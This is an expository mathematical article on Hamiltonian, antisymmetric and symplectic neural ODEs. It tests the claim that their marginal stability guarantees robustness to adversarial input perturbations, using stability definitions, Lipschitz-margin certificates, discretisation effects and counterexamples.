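# Hamiltonian, antisymmetric and symplectic neural ODEs: stability without contraction

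## Neural ODEs, input perturbations and robustness certificates

A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) is a neural network in which the data follow a learned differential equation for a fixed time instead of passing through separate layers. Some neural ODEs use equations from mechanics. Hamiltonian, antisymmetric and symplectic networks conserve an energy or a volume, or have a linearisation that only oscillates. Their designers chose these structures to keep training signals from fading or blowing up in a deep network.

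Some of the designers expected a second benefit. Galimberti, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2021) wrote in *A unified framework for Hamiltonian deep neural networks* that marginal stability, meaning solutions that neither decay to zero nor diverge, "guarantees reduced sensitivity to perturbations and adversarial attacks on the input features". They credited the result to Haber and Ruthotto, whose *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proposed several of the early designs. An adversarial attack is a change to the input, often too small for a person to notice, chosen to make the network answer wrongly. A guarantee against such changes is a strong claim, and testing it requires some definitions.

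### A network as a flow

The equation is

y'(t) = f(y(t), t), for t from 0 to T.

Here y is the hidden state, a list of n numbers, and f is a vector field with learned weights. The input sets y(0), the network's output is y(T), and the flow map takes y(0) to y(T). A classifier usually adds some processing before and after the flow map. In *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs* (Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate, 2022), an input layer turns an image into y(0) and an output layer turns y(T) into one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

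Neural ODEs grew out of residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the state it receives: y_{j+1} = y_j + h·f(y_j, t_j). This is Euler's method with step h for the differential equation y′ = f(y, t). In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) took the limit of many layers and small steps and solved the resulting equation with a standard solver. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their network had a test error of 0.42%, against 0.41% for a residual network with nearly three times as many parameters.

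A neural ODE behaves much like a very deep residual network, but guarantees for the flow do not automatically hold for the layers. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry, 2025) uses the harmonic oscillator as an example. Its exact flow conserves energy and keeps the distance between any two states fixed, but each Euler step of size h multiplies the energy by 1 + h². With h = 0.1, a hundred layers multiply the energy by about 2.7 and the distance between any two states by about 1.6.

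### One matrix for perturbations and gradients

Take an input y(0) and a slightly different one, y(0) + v. Write δ(t) for the difference between the two trajectories. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

δ' = f(y + δ, t) − f(y, t) ≈ Df(y(t), t)·δ,

where the Jacobian Df is the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to the state. The approximation becomes exact as v shrinks. The equation for δ is linear, so its solution has the form δ(t) = Φ(t)v, and the sensitivity matrix Φ(t) = ∂y(t)/∂y(0) obeys

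Φ'(t) = Df(y(t), t)·Φ(t), with Φ(0) = I.

The norm ‖Φ(T)‖ is the largest factor by which the network can stretch a small perturbation of that input. A different input follows a different trajectory with different Jacobians, so it has a different Φ.

During training, a loss function measures the error at y(T), and a(t) denotes the gradient of the loss with respect to the state at time t. Chen and colleagues derive the equation a' = −Dfᵀa, which the solver runs backward from T to 0. The derivative of aᵀδ is −aᵀDf·δ + aᵀDf·δ = 0, so aᵀδ has the same value at both ends of the network. Since this holds for every initial perturbation v, a(0) = Φ(T)ᵀa(T). The backward pass therefore multiplies the gradient by the transpose of the matrix that carries perturbations forward, and the two matrices have the same norm.

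Training depends on the matrices ∂y(T)/∂y(s) for all s between 0 and T, because the weights act throughout that interval, while the effect of an input perturbation depends only on ∂y(T)/∂y(0).

Vanishing and exploding gradients are defined in terms of these matrices. Gradients vanish when the norm of ∂y(T)/∂y(s) tends to zero as the depth between s and T grows, and they explode when it grows without bound. Galimberti, Furieri and colleagues explain in *Hamiltonian Deep Neural Networks Guaranteeing Non-vanishing Gradients by Design* (2021) that vanishing gradients stop training before it reaches a minimum, while exploding gradients make it unstable or cause overflow. The effect can be drastic even on toy problems. Ehrhardt and colleagues trained a plain twelve-layer network to separate two interleaved spirals of points and got 51% test accuracy, about the same as guessing. A two-layer network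 of the same kind reached 79%, and a twelve-layer residual network reached 100%.

Haber and Ruthotto correctly linked exploding gradients to a lack of robustness, since an exploding gradient means the output is unstable with respect to the input. However, a network whose gradients behave well in training is not necessarily robust. Vanishing and exploding gradients describe what happens as depth grows, whereas an attacker faces a network of fixed depth, which may train well even if it multiplies some perturbation by 50. Conversely, a sensitivity near zero ruins training but does not help an attacker.

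### Four kinds of stability

"Stable" has at least four meanings in this literature.

Lyapunov stability is a property of a single solution, often an equilibrium. For every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that any trajectory that starts within δ of the solution stays within ε of it for all later time. This δ can be far smaller than ε, for example a millionth of it. Asymptotic stability also requires trajectories that start close enough to converge to the solution as time goes to infinity, but it doesn't specify how fast they must converge or how close they must start.

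A system is non-expansive if the distance between any two trajectories never exceeds their initial distance. In the definition that Zakwan and colleagues use, a system is contracting if there are constants C > 0 and ρ > 0 such that the distance between any two trajectories at time t is at most C·e^(−ρt) times their initial distance. This definition allows C to be greater than 1, so the distance can grow at first even in a contracting system.

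Three linear systems in the plane show how the properties come apart. Distances in the table are Euclidean.

| System | Lyapunov stable | Asymptotically stable | Non-expansive | Contracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation: y₁' = y₂, y₂' = −y₁ | yes | no | yes | no |
| Decay: y₁' = −y₁, y₂' = −y₂ | yes | yes | yes | yes, C = 1 |
| Delayed decay: y₁' = −y₁ + 10y₂, y₂' = −y₂ | yes | yes | no | yes, C = 10 |

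In a linear system, the difference between two trajectories obeys the same equation as the trajectories themselves. The rotation turns this difference vector without changing its length, so the flow is an isometry, a map that preserves all distances. Haber and Ruthotto used this matrix to illustrate their favoured kind of network, one that "preserves the distances between the features". That description is exact for the linear system, but their network also applies a tanh function to the result, which makes it only approximately true, for states near the origin.

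Plain decay multiplies every distance by e^(−t). It is the least sensitive of the three systems by any measure, but the hardest to train when the network is deep.

The third system has the same eigenvalues as plain decay, both equal to −1. But if it starts at (0, 1), its state at time t is e^(−t)·(10t, 1), whose length rises from 1 to about 3.7 near t = 1 and stays above 1 until t is about 3.6. The length grows because the second coordinate feeds the first faster than the first can decay. *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series* (2026) works through the discrete-time version, where the eigenvalues also determine the long-run decay and the coupling between coordinates controls the earlier behavior.

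The delayed system still counts as contracting. In the weighted norm √(y₁² + 100y₂²), the distance between any two of its trajectories falls at least as fast as e^(−t/2) from the start. Converting this bound to Euclidean distance introduces a factor of up to 10, so C = 10. Whether a network using this flow can amplify a perturbation therefore depends on the stopping time T, even though the eigenvalues stay the same. The flow multiplies the worst perturbation by 3.7 at T = 1, but by T = 10 it has reduced every perturbation to less than 0.5% of its original size.

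An asymptotically stable linear system with constant coefficients is also contracting in some norm, but an asymptotically stable nonlinear system need not be. Suppose the state decays toward the origin at the rate e^(−t) while circling it at an angular speed equal to its squared distance from the origin. Every trajectory approaches the origin, but neighbours at slightly different distances turn at different speeds. If two trajectories start close together on the same ray, about 10 units out, they are roughly 32 times as far apart at time 1. From 100 units out, the factor is about 3,200, and no finite factor covers all inputs. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) makes the same distinction between Lyapunov theory, which deals with stability about an equilibrium, and contraction theory, which deals with the convergence of any two trajectories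 to each other.

### Certificates and the margin rule

A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size, called the certified radius, changes the prediction for a given input. In *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) formally require the classifier to return the correct label for every perturbation τ with ‖τ‖ ≤ ε.

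A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. Attack programs search the region around an input, usually by following gradients, and stop after a set number of steps. If an attack succeeds at distance 0.5, the certified radius must be smaller than 0.5. If it fails, either no adversarial example exists within the region searched or the search missed it. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) recall in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that many of the defences accepted at one leading machine-learning conference that year were found inadequate soon after the organisers announced the acceptances. Meunier and colleagues mention two 2020 defences for neural ODEs that relied on a particular discretisation to make gradient attacks harder to compute, and neither came with a provable guarantee.

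A certificate can come instead from a Lipschitz constant. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if ‖F(x) − F(z)‖ ≤ L·‖x − z‖ for all x and z. Let F(x) be the vector of class scores, and let the margin be the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that, in the Euclidean norm, the prediction cannot change within a distance of

margin / (√2·L).

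A perturbation v changes the score vector by some d with ‖d‖ ≤ L‖v‖. The gap between the predicted class and a rival changes by the difference of two entries of d, which is the inner product of d with a vector containing one +1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so no gap can shrink by more than √2·L‖v‖, and the predicted class keeps the highest score as long as this is less than the margin.

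If the top two scores are 3 and 2, the margin is 1, and with L = 2 the certified radius is 1/(2√2), or about 0.35. Ehrhardt and colleagues use 2L in the denominator, which gives 0.25. Their version is also correct, but it allows for both scores changing by the full L‖v‖ at once, which the Euclidean norm rules out.

The rule requires a Lipschitz constant L for the whole map from input to scores. The product of the Lipschitz constants of the input layer, the flow map and the output layer is a valid L. The flow map's constant is the largest value of ‖Φ(T)‖ over all starting states, so the proof has to bound ‖Φ(T)‖ from above for every trajectory. Computing ‖Φ(T)‖ at a few thousand test images gives only a lower bound on that constant, which isn't enough for a certificate.

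The certificate needs a bound on sensitivity that is small relative to the margin, so L does not have to be less than 1. Shrinking all distances equally does not improve robustness. If the flow shrinks them by a factor of 100 before a linear output layer, the margin also shrinks by a factor of 100, apart from any constant offsets in the scores, and the radius stays the same.

If f has a Lipschitz constant M, the flow map has a Lipschitz constant of at most e^(MT). With M = 5 and T = 2 this bound is about 22,000, so a margin of 1 gives a certified radius of 0.00003, which is valid but too small to be useful. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured a milder version of this problem in an ordinary image classifier. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median perturbation their attacks needed was 0.97. Most of that gap came from an L about forty times too large. When they built the margin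 rule into training, the median certified radius rose to 1.02, and attacks typically found perturbations only 1.7 times the certified radius.

A neural ODE with a tight L built into its equations would avoid much of this looseness. The claim that marginally stable networks resist attacks therefore depends on which of the four kinds of stability gives an L small enough to use.

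## How antisymmetric, Hamiltonian and symplectic networks are built

Haber and Ruthotto wanted a deep network whose forward pass does not amplify small deviations in the data and whose training can recover good weights from examples. They treated the second requirement as an inverse problem, which means inferring hidden causes from observed effects. The second requirement shaped their networks more than the first.

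### Three weight matrices

They start from the equation y' = σ(Ky + b), where K is a square weight matrix, b is a bias vector, and the activation function σ acts on each coordinate separately. They compared three choices of K in residual networks with tanh activations, ten identical layers and a step size of h = 0.1. The last column of the table gives the distance after the tenth layer between two of their inputs, (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1), which start 0.28 apart.

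| Eigenvalues of K | Differential equation | Distance after ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | y₁' = tanh(2y₁), y₂' = tanh(2y₂ − 2y₁) | 1.2 |
| −2 and −2 | y₁' = tanh(2y₂ − 2y₁), y₂' = tanh(−2y₂) | 0.08 |
| i and −i | y₁' = tanh(y₂), y₂' = tanh(−y₁) | 0.30 |

The first network sends two similar inputs in opposite directions and was rejected as unstable. The third roughly preserves the distance between inputs, and most of the small increase in distance comes from the Euler steps.

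The second network passes their stability test, but they rejected it because it "annihilates differences in the features". With 50 layers instead of ten, the two inputs would end up 0.00004 apart, and the gradients would vanish. They compared learning in such a network to solving the heat equation backwards. Once the temperature along a rod has evened out, there is no way to tell where the rod was hot.

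They therefore avoided contraction. They allowed that a moderately lossy network might handle noisy inputs better, but their rule for deep networks was to keep the real parts of the eigenvalues close to zero. This meant giving up the simplest upper bound on sensitivity. A flow that contracts with C = 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 at any depth.

### Antisymmetric weights

An antisymmetric matrix A satisfies Aᵀ = −A. Its diagonal is zero, and each entry below the diagonal is minus its mirror image above. Any square matrix minus its own transpose is antisymmetric, which gives their first design:

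y' = σ((K − Kᵀ)y + b).

Training can change K freely, and the layer's weight matrix stays antisymmetric after every update. However, a layer with n coordinates has only n(n − 1)/2 independent weights instead of n². Their version also includes a small damping term.

The eigenvalues of a real antisymmetric matrix are imaginary. But the Jacobian governs how perturbations evolve, and for the network y' = σ(Ky + b) it is DK, where D is the diagonal matrix of activation slopes at the current state. Controlling the eigenvalues of the weight matrix K is not enough in general, although Haber and Ruthotto reasoned that it was, on the grounds that the slopes are never negative. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −3) and (1, −2) has two eigenvalues with real part −1/2. If the first unit has slope 1 and the second is nearly saturated, with slope 0.1, the Jacobian has two positive eigenvalues, about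 0.64 and 0.16.

Antisymmetric weights avoid this problem. When all the slopes are positive, DA has the same eigenvalues as D^(1/2)·A·D^(1/2), which is antisymmetric, so the eigenvalues stay imaginary at every state. But DA is not antisymmetric unless all the slopes are equal.

### Second-order and paired systems

Their other two designs borrow from mechanics. A Hamiltonian system has positions y, momenta z and an energy H, called the Hamiltonian, and it moves according to

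y' = ∂H/∂z, z' = −∂H/∂y.

For a unit mass with potential energy f(y), the Hamiltonian is ½‖z‖² + f(y), and eliminating z gives Newton's law, y'' = −∇f(y). They replaced the force with a network layer:

y'' = σ(Ky + b), with y'(0) = 0 and K = −CᵀC.

Writing K as −CᵀC ensures that it has no positive eigenvalues. They called such networks "Hamiltonian inspired", and the hedge is justified, since σ(Ky + b) is not in general the gradient of any potential. A different energy does the job here. Let σ̃ be a function whose derivative is σ. With fixed weights, the quantity

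½‖Cy'‖² + Σσ̃(Ky + b)

stays constant, where the sum runs over the coordinates. The first term changes at the rate (y')ᵀCᵀCσ and the second at exactly minus that rate. The cancellation depends on K being symmetric.

In *Constructing Gradient Controllable Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hamiltonian Dynamics*, Rusch, Pearson and Zygalakis (2019) used the same second-order equation in a recurrent network, which updates its state once for each item in a sequence. They left the weight matrix W unrestricted and described the system as Hamiltonian in any number of dimensions. This is correct for a single coordinate, but with more, the energy they wrote down exists only if the matrix DW is symmetric at every state, a condition that a freely trained W will not satisfy. Their bound on sensitivity also covers only a single coordinate, and it assumes an initial speed greater than the total time T. The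 bound grows in proportion to T, so they recommend a step size of about 1/N for a sequence of length N, which keeps T near 1.

Haber and Ruthotto's third design puts no constraint on the weights. It splits the state into two parts that drive each other:

y' = σ(Kz + b₁), z' = −σ(Kᵀy + b₂).

The input goes into y(0), and z(0) is zero. Stacking y and z into one vector gives a weight matrix with K in its upper right block, −Kᵀ in its lower left block and zeros elsewhere. This matrix is antisymmetric for every K. K need not be square, so y and z can have different lengths.

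### The general Hamiltonian network

These papers did not give a precise Hamiltonian for the paired network, as Galimberti and colleagues pointed out. They supplied one by starting from the energy and deriving the layer. Their general equation is

y' = J∇H(y),

where the structure matrix J is antisymmetric. The gradient ∇H points in the direction in which the energy rises fastest. For any vector x, xᵀJx = 0, so J∇H is perpendicular to ∇H, and the state moves along a surface of constant energy.

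For the energy they take a sum of integrated activations, H(y) = Σσ̃(Ky + b). If σ is tanh, σ̃(x) is log cosh x, which looks like x²/2 near zero and like |x| far from it. The chain rule gives ∇H = Kᵀσ(Ky + b), so the network is

y' = JKᵀσ(Ky + b).

The simplest case has two coordinates, K = I, b = 0 and a J that turns vectors by 90 degrees. The energy is log cosh y₁ + log cosh y₂, and the state circles the origin on a closed curve. This curve is nearly round when it is small and closer to a tilted square when it is large.

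How the energy changes over time depends on whether the weights do:

dH/dt = ∇HᵀJ∇H + ∂H/∂t.

The first term is always zero. The second is the change in H at a fixed state, and it is zero only if K and b are the same in every layer. Suppose the state is (1, 0) and one layer has K = I while the next has K = 2I. H jumps from about 0.4 to 1.3 although the state has not changed. Trained networks normally have different weights in each layer, so H is not conserved from input to output. During training, both groups penalise differences between neighbouring layers' weights, which slows the change in H but does not stop it.

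Even with fixed weights, conserving energy does not guarantee that the state stays bounded. It does for tanh when K is invertible, because the energy then grows in every direction and each energy surface is bounded. But if K has a single nonzero entry, so that H = log cosh y₁, the same J gives y₁' = 0 and y₂' = tanh(y₁). The energy and y₁ stay constant, while y₂ drifts away at constant speed.

An antisymmetric network is Hamiltonian in this sense if its weight matrix A is invertible. Setting K = A and J = −A⁻¹ gives JKᵀ = I, which reduces the general equation to y' = σ(Ay + b). A can be invertible only when n is even, because det A = det Aᵀ = (−1)ⁿ det A, so det A = 0 for odd n. For odd n, Galimberti and colleagues add a coordinate that starts at zero. The paired network is the special case in which A has the block form above, and its block K must be square and invertible.

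For conservation alone, the inverse is unnecessary. With fixed weights, Σσ̃(Ay + b) changes at the rate σᵀAσ, which is zero for every antisymmetric A. What the inverse supplies is the structure matrix, and here J depends on the weights. If the weights differ between layers, so does J, whereas the theorem that rules out vanishing gradients requires J to be constant. A later variant of the paired system meets this requirement:

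y' = K₁ᵀσ(K₁z + b₁), z' = −K₂ᵀσ(K₂y + b₂).

Its J consists of an identity block and a minus identity block, whatever K₁ and K₂ are.

The general form also allows extra structure in K, such as convolutions or fixed zeros. One experiment divided a network among eight nodes that could exchange data only with nearby nodes. With four layers and 112 parameters per layer, this network classified all test points of a spiral data set correctly. The unrestricted version needed 272 parameters per layer for the same result.

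### Forward Euler

All of this holds for the exact flow, but forward Euler layers lose some of it, as the harmonic oscillator showed. If the oscillator has frequency ω, each layer multiplies every distance by

√(1 + h²ω²).

With ω = 1 and h = 0.1, this compounds to a factor of about 145 over 1,000 layers.

Haber and Ruthotto state the standard condition for a stable Euler network, |1 + hλ| ≤ 1 for every eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian, and advise a sufficiently small step. For a nonzero imaginary eigenvalue λ = iω, the left side is √(1 + h²ω²), which exceeds 1 for every positive h, so no step size satisfies the condition. They therefore added the damping term to the Euler version of their antisymmetric network.

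Smaller steps do help if the total time stays fixed. Covering T = 100 with h = 0.01 takes 10,000 layers, and these stretch distances by a factor of only 1.65. The growth becomes a problem when a designer makes the network deeper without shrinking h. With bounded weights, a tanh activation limits how far each layer can move the state itself. ReLU, which passes positive values through unchanged, sets no such limit.

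### Semi-implicit Euler and Verlet

A small change to the update removes most of the drift. Write the oscillator with frequency 1 as p' = −q, q' = p. Semi-implicit Euler updates p first and then uses the new p to update q:

p_{j+1} = p_j − h·q_j

q_{j+1} = q_j + h·p_{j+1} = h·p_j + (1 − h²)·q_j.

The matrix for this step has rows (1, −h) and (h, 1 − h²). Its determinant is (1 − h²) + h² = 1, so the step preserves area exactly. Forward Euler has determinant 1 + h².

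The step is still not an isometry. With h = 0.1, it sends the vector (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), which is half a percent longer, and (0, 1) to (−0.1, 0.99), which is half a percent shorter. Over many layers the state rotates, and the stretching and shrinking largely cancel. The method exactly conserves p² − hpq + q², so the state stays on a nearly circular ellipse. At h = 0.1, distances grow by at most about 5% over any number of layers, whereas forward Euler multiplies them by 145 over 1,000 layers.

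That bound comes from the small step and the fixed weights. A determinant of 1 is not enough to guarantee it. At h = 2.1, the determinant is still 1, but each layer stretches one direction by a factor of almost 1.9 and shrinks another by the same factor. For frequency ω, the step must satisfy hω < 2. In a trained network, ω depends on the learned weights, so this condition limits how large they can become.

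In the plane, a matrix with determinant 1 is the same thing as a symplectic matrix. In higher dimensions, the symplectic condition ΦᵀJΦ = J is stricter than volume preservation. Galimberti and colleagues prove that their semi-implicit Euler layers satisfy it when J is constant and couples the two halves of the state only to each other, and from this they derive their lower bound on sensitivity. With general weights, the new p appears on both sides of the update, and each layer has to solve an equation to find it. They avoid this by giving each half of the state its own weights:

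p_{j+1} = p_j − h·XᵀK_qᵀσ(K_q q_j + b_q)

q_{j+1} = q_j + h·XK_pᵀσ(K_p p_{j+1} + b_p),

where X is the lower left block of J. Each line changes one half of the state by a function of the other half. Such a map is a shear, like pushing the top of a deck of cards sideways. It preserves volume and is easy to undo, but it can stretch a great deal. A plane shear with matrix rows (1, −10) and (0, 1) has determinant 1 and multiplies the length of some vector by about 10. Large weights can therefore make a single symplectic layer very sensitive.

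Haber and Ruthotto used two close relatives of this method. For the paired network they chose Verlet integration, which evaluates z halfway between the steps for y, and which Galimberti and colleagues note coincides with semi-implicit Euler here. For the second-order network they chose the leapfrog method:

y_{j+1} = 2y_j − y_{j−1} + h²σ(Ky_j + b).

They ran both methods through 5,000 identical layers, and the features neither exploded nor vanished, though the demonstration used only one weight matrix per method and two inputs. They describe the Hamiltonian as preserved for fixed weights and small steps. Rusch and colleagues write, more accurately, that symplectic methods almost preserve it over very long times. For the oscillator, for example, p² + q² varies slightly while p² − hpq + q² stays constant.

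### What Hamiltonian networks can represent

Zakwan, d'Angelo and Ferrari-Trecate (2023), in *Universal Approximation Property of Hamiltonian Deep Neural Networks*, proved that Hamiltonian networks can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired, despite their constrained structure. Their network has a linear term added to its energy. The input ξ goes into p, q starts at zero, and the output is the final value of q.

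The proof uses weights for which p only shifts by constants from layer to layer, while each layer adds a term A_jσ(W_jξ + d_j) to q. After N layers, q is the sum of N such terms, which is a network with one hidden layer. A classical theorem guarantees that such sums can approximate any continuous function.

The Hamiltonian form requires A_j = hXW_jᵀ, so choosing A_j freely requires a different X, and hence a different J, for each layer. If X is fixed, this construction yields only functions of the form X∇Ψ(ξ), where Ψ is a scalar function. With X = I, for example, it cannot produce a 90-degree rotation of the plane. However, the proof that gradients cannot vanish assumes a constant J. Zakwan and colleagues state that their networks are universal approximators and have non-vanishing gradients, but the two proofs cover different sets of weights. Another construction might achieve universal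 approximation with a constant J.

They also bound the error for sigmoid-shaped activations and inputs in [−1, 1]ⁿ by

2^(n/2)·C_f / √N,

where C_f measures how rapidly the target function oscillates. Halving this bound takes four times as many layers. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, 2^(n/2) is about 10¹¹⁸, so the bound gives no useful guidance about image classifiers. Their own experiment fitted a cosine wave of a single variable, and the training loss fell as the networks gained parameters.

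A family of networks that can approximate every continuous function includes arbitrarily steep ones, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for the whole family. The finite constant L used in a robustness certificate has to come from limits on the weights or some further restriction on the architecture.

### Accuracy on clean data

The early experiments tested whether the structure reduces accuracy on unperturbed data. On MNIST, Haber and Ruthotto compared three 16-layer networks and found validation errors of 1.53% for an ordinary residual network, 1.38% for the antisymmetric one and 1.58% for the paired one. The best and worst differ by 20 images out of 10,000, so the networks effectively tied. On a pair of interleaved spirals called the Swiss roll, the residual network reached its best accuracy with 1,024 layers, while the paired network reached its best with 32 and did no better with 1,024.

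Galimberti and colleagues tested their general form against the older designs on the same kind of spirals. With four layers, the forward Euler version classified 93.6% of test points correctly and the semi-implicit version 84.3%, while the three older designs ranged from 77.1% to 90.1%. With 64 layers, all five scored at least 99.8%. The forward Euler version probably did better in shallow networks because it has 20 parameters per layer, while the older designs have 8 to 12. Galimberti and colleagues report that networks with equal numbers of parameters perform similarly.

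The choice of J can matter too. In their earlier conference paper, Galimberti and colleagues tried a J that couples every coordinate to every other, again with forward Euler steps. A four-layer network with this J reached 98.9% on the spirals, with as many parameters as the version that scored 93.6%.

Galimberti and colleagues tested Hamiltonian layers on image classification. A convolutional layer followed directly by an output layer scored 92.64% on the MNIST test set. Adding eight Hamiltonian layers in between raised this to 98.38%, compared with 98.26% for eight layers of the older paired design. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a larger Hamiltonian network reached 92.27% with 0.97 million parameters. A standard 56-layer residual network was more accurate, reaching 93.68% with 0.85 million parameters.

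The structure helped most clearly in training deep networks. In classifying points from two interlocking half-moons, a plain 32-layer network stayed at 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, while a semi-implicit Hamiltonian network of the same depth reached 100%. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the Hamiltonian design, because ordinary residual networks also train well at such depths.

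These accuracy figures do not measure robustness. In the conference paper, Galimberti and colleagues infer robustness from a plot of the decision regions for the two-dimensional data. They observe that the points do not lie close to the boundary, which they describe as "confirming the robustness of classification against perturbation of input features". Distance to the boundary is the right quantity to check, and a plot can show it in two dimensions, but not for an image with hundreds of pixels. The points' distance from the boundary may also be due as much to the easy data as to the network.

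### A shared name, and later uses

The name "Hamiltonian neural network" also refers to a different kind of model, which Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski introduced in 2019. As Galimberti and colleagues explain, those networks learn the energy function of a mechanical system. The state is a physical position and momentum, time is physical time, and a good model predicts how the system will move. In a Hamiltonian classifier, the energy has no physical meaning and time is only the depth in the network. A double pendulum amplifies tiny differences in its starting position, so an accurate model of one should do the same, but that sensitivity would be a weakness in a classifier.

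The classifier designs were still in use in 2025 for learning on graphs. A graph network keeps a state for each node, such as an atom in a molecule or a person in a social network, and each layer passes information between neighbours. Information from a node 20 links away needs 20 layers to arrive, and it can fade on the way. Gravina (2024), in *Information propagation dynamics in Deep Graph Networks*, addresses this with antisymmetric weights, and in a second design also makes the exchange between neighbours antisymmetric. A third design uses port-Hamiltonian dynamics, which include terms that let energy enter or leave. It aims to balance carrying information over long distances against being able to discard it. Papers on the second and third designs appeared in 2025 at the AAAI and ICLR conferences respectively.

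## Why imaginary eigenvalues do not bound the growth of a perturbation

The stability claims for antisymmetric networks rest on an argument about eigenvalues. In the network y' = σ(Ay + b), the matrix A is antisymmetric and the activation function σ, such as tanh, always has a positive slope.

1. The Jacobian at any state is DA, where D is the diagonal matrix of activation slopes.
2. All eigenvalues of DA are imaginary.
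3. Perturbations therefore neither grow nor shrink, and gradients neither explode nor vanish.

The first two steps are correct. The third holds, up to a constant factor, if the Jacobian stays the same from time 0 to T. In a nonlinear network, D changes with the state, so the Jacobian changes too, even if every layer has the same weights.

### The constant-Jacobian assumption

Gravina, Bacciu and Gallicchio (2022), in *Anti-Symmetric DGN*, spelled out the third step for a network that learns on graphs. They start from the exact equation Φ' = Df·Φ for the sensitivity matrix. They then assume that the Jacobian "does not change significantly over time", which lets them write the solution as a matrix exponential:

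Φ(t) = e^(tDf) = Q·e^(tΛ)·Q⁻¹.

The diagonal matrix Λ holds the eigenvalues and the columns of Q are the eigenvectors. An imaginary eigenvalue iω contributes the factor e^(iωt), whose absolute value is always 1. This has been taken to imply that the magnitude of Φ is constant and that no gradient can vanish or explode.

This is slightly too strong even for a constant Jacobian, because Q and Q⁻¹ can stretch vectors. Suppose two units have slopes 1 and 1/4, so that perturbations follow y₁' = −y₂, y₂' = y₁/4. The eigenvalues are ±i/2, but a perturbation that starts at (0, 1) moves along an ellipse to (−2, 0) and doubles in length. For a constant DA, the stretching factor is at most the square root of the largest slope divided by the smallest. That bound doesn't depend on depth, but it can be large. A tanh unit with an input of 5 has a slope of about 0.0002, so pairing it with an unsaturated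 unit allows a perturbation to grow by a factor of 74.

In a general Hamiltonian network, a perturbation can also grow when the Jacobian is constant along each trajectory. The earlier example y₁' = 0, y₂' = tanh(y₁) has such a Jacobian, and both its eigenvalues are zero. Yet a change v in y₁ shifts y₂ by s·t·v after time t, where s is the slope of tanh at y₁. The sensitivity grows in proportion to depth because this Jacobian has too few independent eigenvectors to form an invertible Q.

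Haber and Ruthotto allowed for some change in the Jacobian. They called the differential equation stable if no eigenvalue of the Jacobian has a positive real part and the weight matrix K(t) is "changing sufficiently slow". Their penalty on differences between neighbouring layers was meant to ensure this slow change, but it acts on the weights, and D can change while the weights stay fixed. They also gave no threshold for "sufficiently slow". Meunier and colleagues objected that the definition is blurry and that the stability property "only relies on intuition".

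Haber and Ruthotto pointed to a more accurate criterion that uses "kinematic" eigenvalues instead of ordinary ones. These come from a time-varying change of coordinates that diagonalises the whole system. Galimberti and colleagues explain that finding this change of coordinates is as hard as solving for the sensitivity matrix, so the criterion saves no work.

Other designs adopted the slow-change condition. In *AntisymmetricRNN*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2019) applied the differential-equation view to recurrent networks. According to Galimberti and colleagues, they conjectured that gradients would not explode at any depth if the weights were fixed and the state varied slowly enough. Gravina and colleagues extended their own result to layers with different weights under a similar condition.

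A second problem with their graph network is that the Jacobian in their proof describes only how a node's state responds to itself, while a perturbation can also travel to a neighbour and come back. For example, suppose two linked nodes hold one number each and follow x₁' = tanh(x₂) and x₂' = tanh(x₁). A one-by-one antisymmetric matrix is zero, so each node's own Jacobian is zero and satisfies the condition. But the Jacobian of the whole graph has eigenvalues 1 and −1 at the origin, so a small perturbation there can grow like e^t. The later design in Gravina's thesis addresses this problem by also making the exchange between nodes antisymmetric.

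The network still did well in experiments. When Gravina and colleagues trained it to predict shortest-path distances on random graphs of 25 to 35 nodes, its mean squared error was almost 200 times lower than that of the best competing design. This is good evidence that the network carries information across a graph, but weaker evidence for the proof, because the trained layers included a damping term that the proof leaves out and the experiment did not measure the effect of small changes to the input.

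### A linear system that grows fourfold per cycle

Eigenvalues do not determine the stability of a linear system y' = M(t)y whose matrix changes with time. *Instability in linear cooperative systems of ordinary differential equations* (Mierczyński, 2014) describes stability as "in no relation to the sign of the real parts" of the eigenvalues. In a simple example from *A Treatise on Stability of Autonomous and Non-autonomous Systems* (2013), the matrix has rows (−1, e^(2t)) and (0, −1). Both eigenvalues are always −1, yet the first coordinate eventually grows like e^t.

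One entry of that matrix grows without limit, which cannot happen in a network with bounded weights. A better example for antisymmetric networks needs only two slopes, 1 and a, with a between 0 and 1. Let A have rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and let the two units take turns having the smaller slope. The Jacobian DA then alternates between

M₁ = [[0, −1], [a, 0]] and M₂ = [[0, −a], [1, 0]].

Both matrices have eigenvalues ±i√a at all times. On its own, each would carry a perturbation around an ellipse with period 2π/√a, forever.

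Now apply each matrix for a quarter of that period. Since M₁² = M₂² = −aI, the exponential of either matrix over a quarter period is the matrix itself divided by √a. Applying M₁ and then M₂ gives

(M₂/√a)·(M₁/√a) = M₂M₁/a = diag(−a, −1/a).

With a = 1/4, each cycle takes 2π units of time and multiplies the second coordinate by −4, so ten cycles stretch the perturbation by a factor of more than a million.

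For example, under M₁ the perturbation (0, 1) follows the ellipse y₁² + 4y₂² = 4 to (−2, 0), one of the two points on it farthest from the origin. The Jacobian then switches to M₂, and the perturbation follows the ellipse 4y₁² + y₂² = 16. On this ellipse (−2, 0) is one of the two points nearest to the origin, so the perturbation moves outward again, to (0, −4). Each matrix conserves its own weighted length, but the two lengths differ, and the switches are timed so that the perturbation grows. A child on a swing gains height in a similar way, by shifting weight at the right points of each swing.

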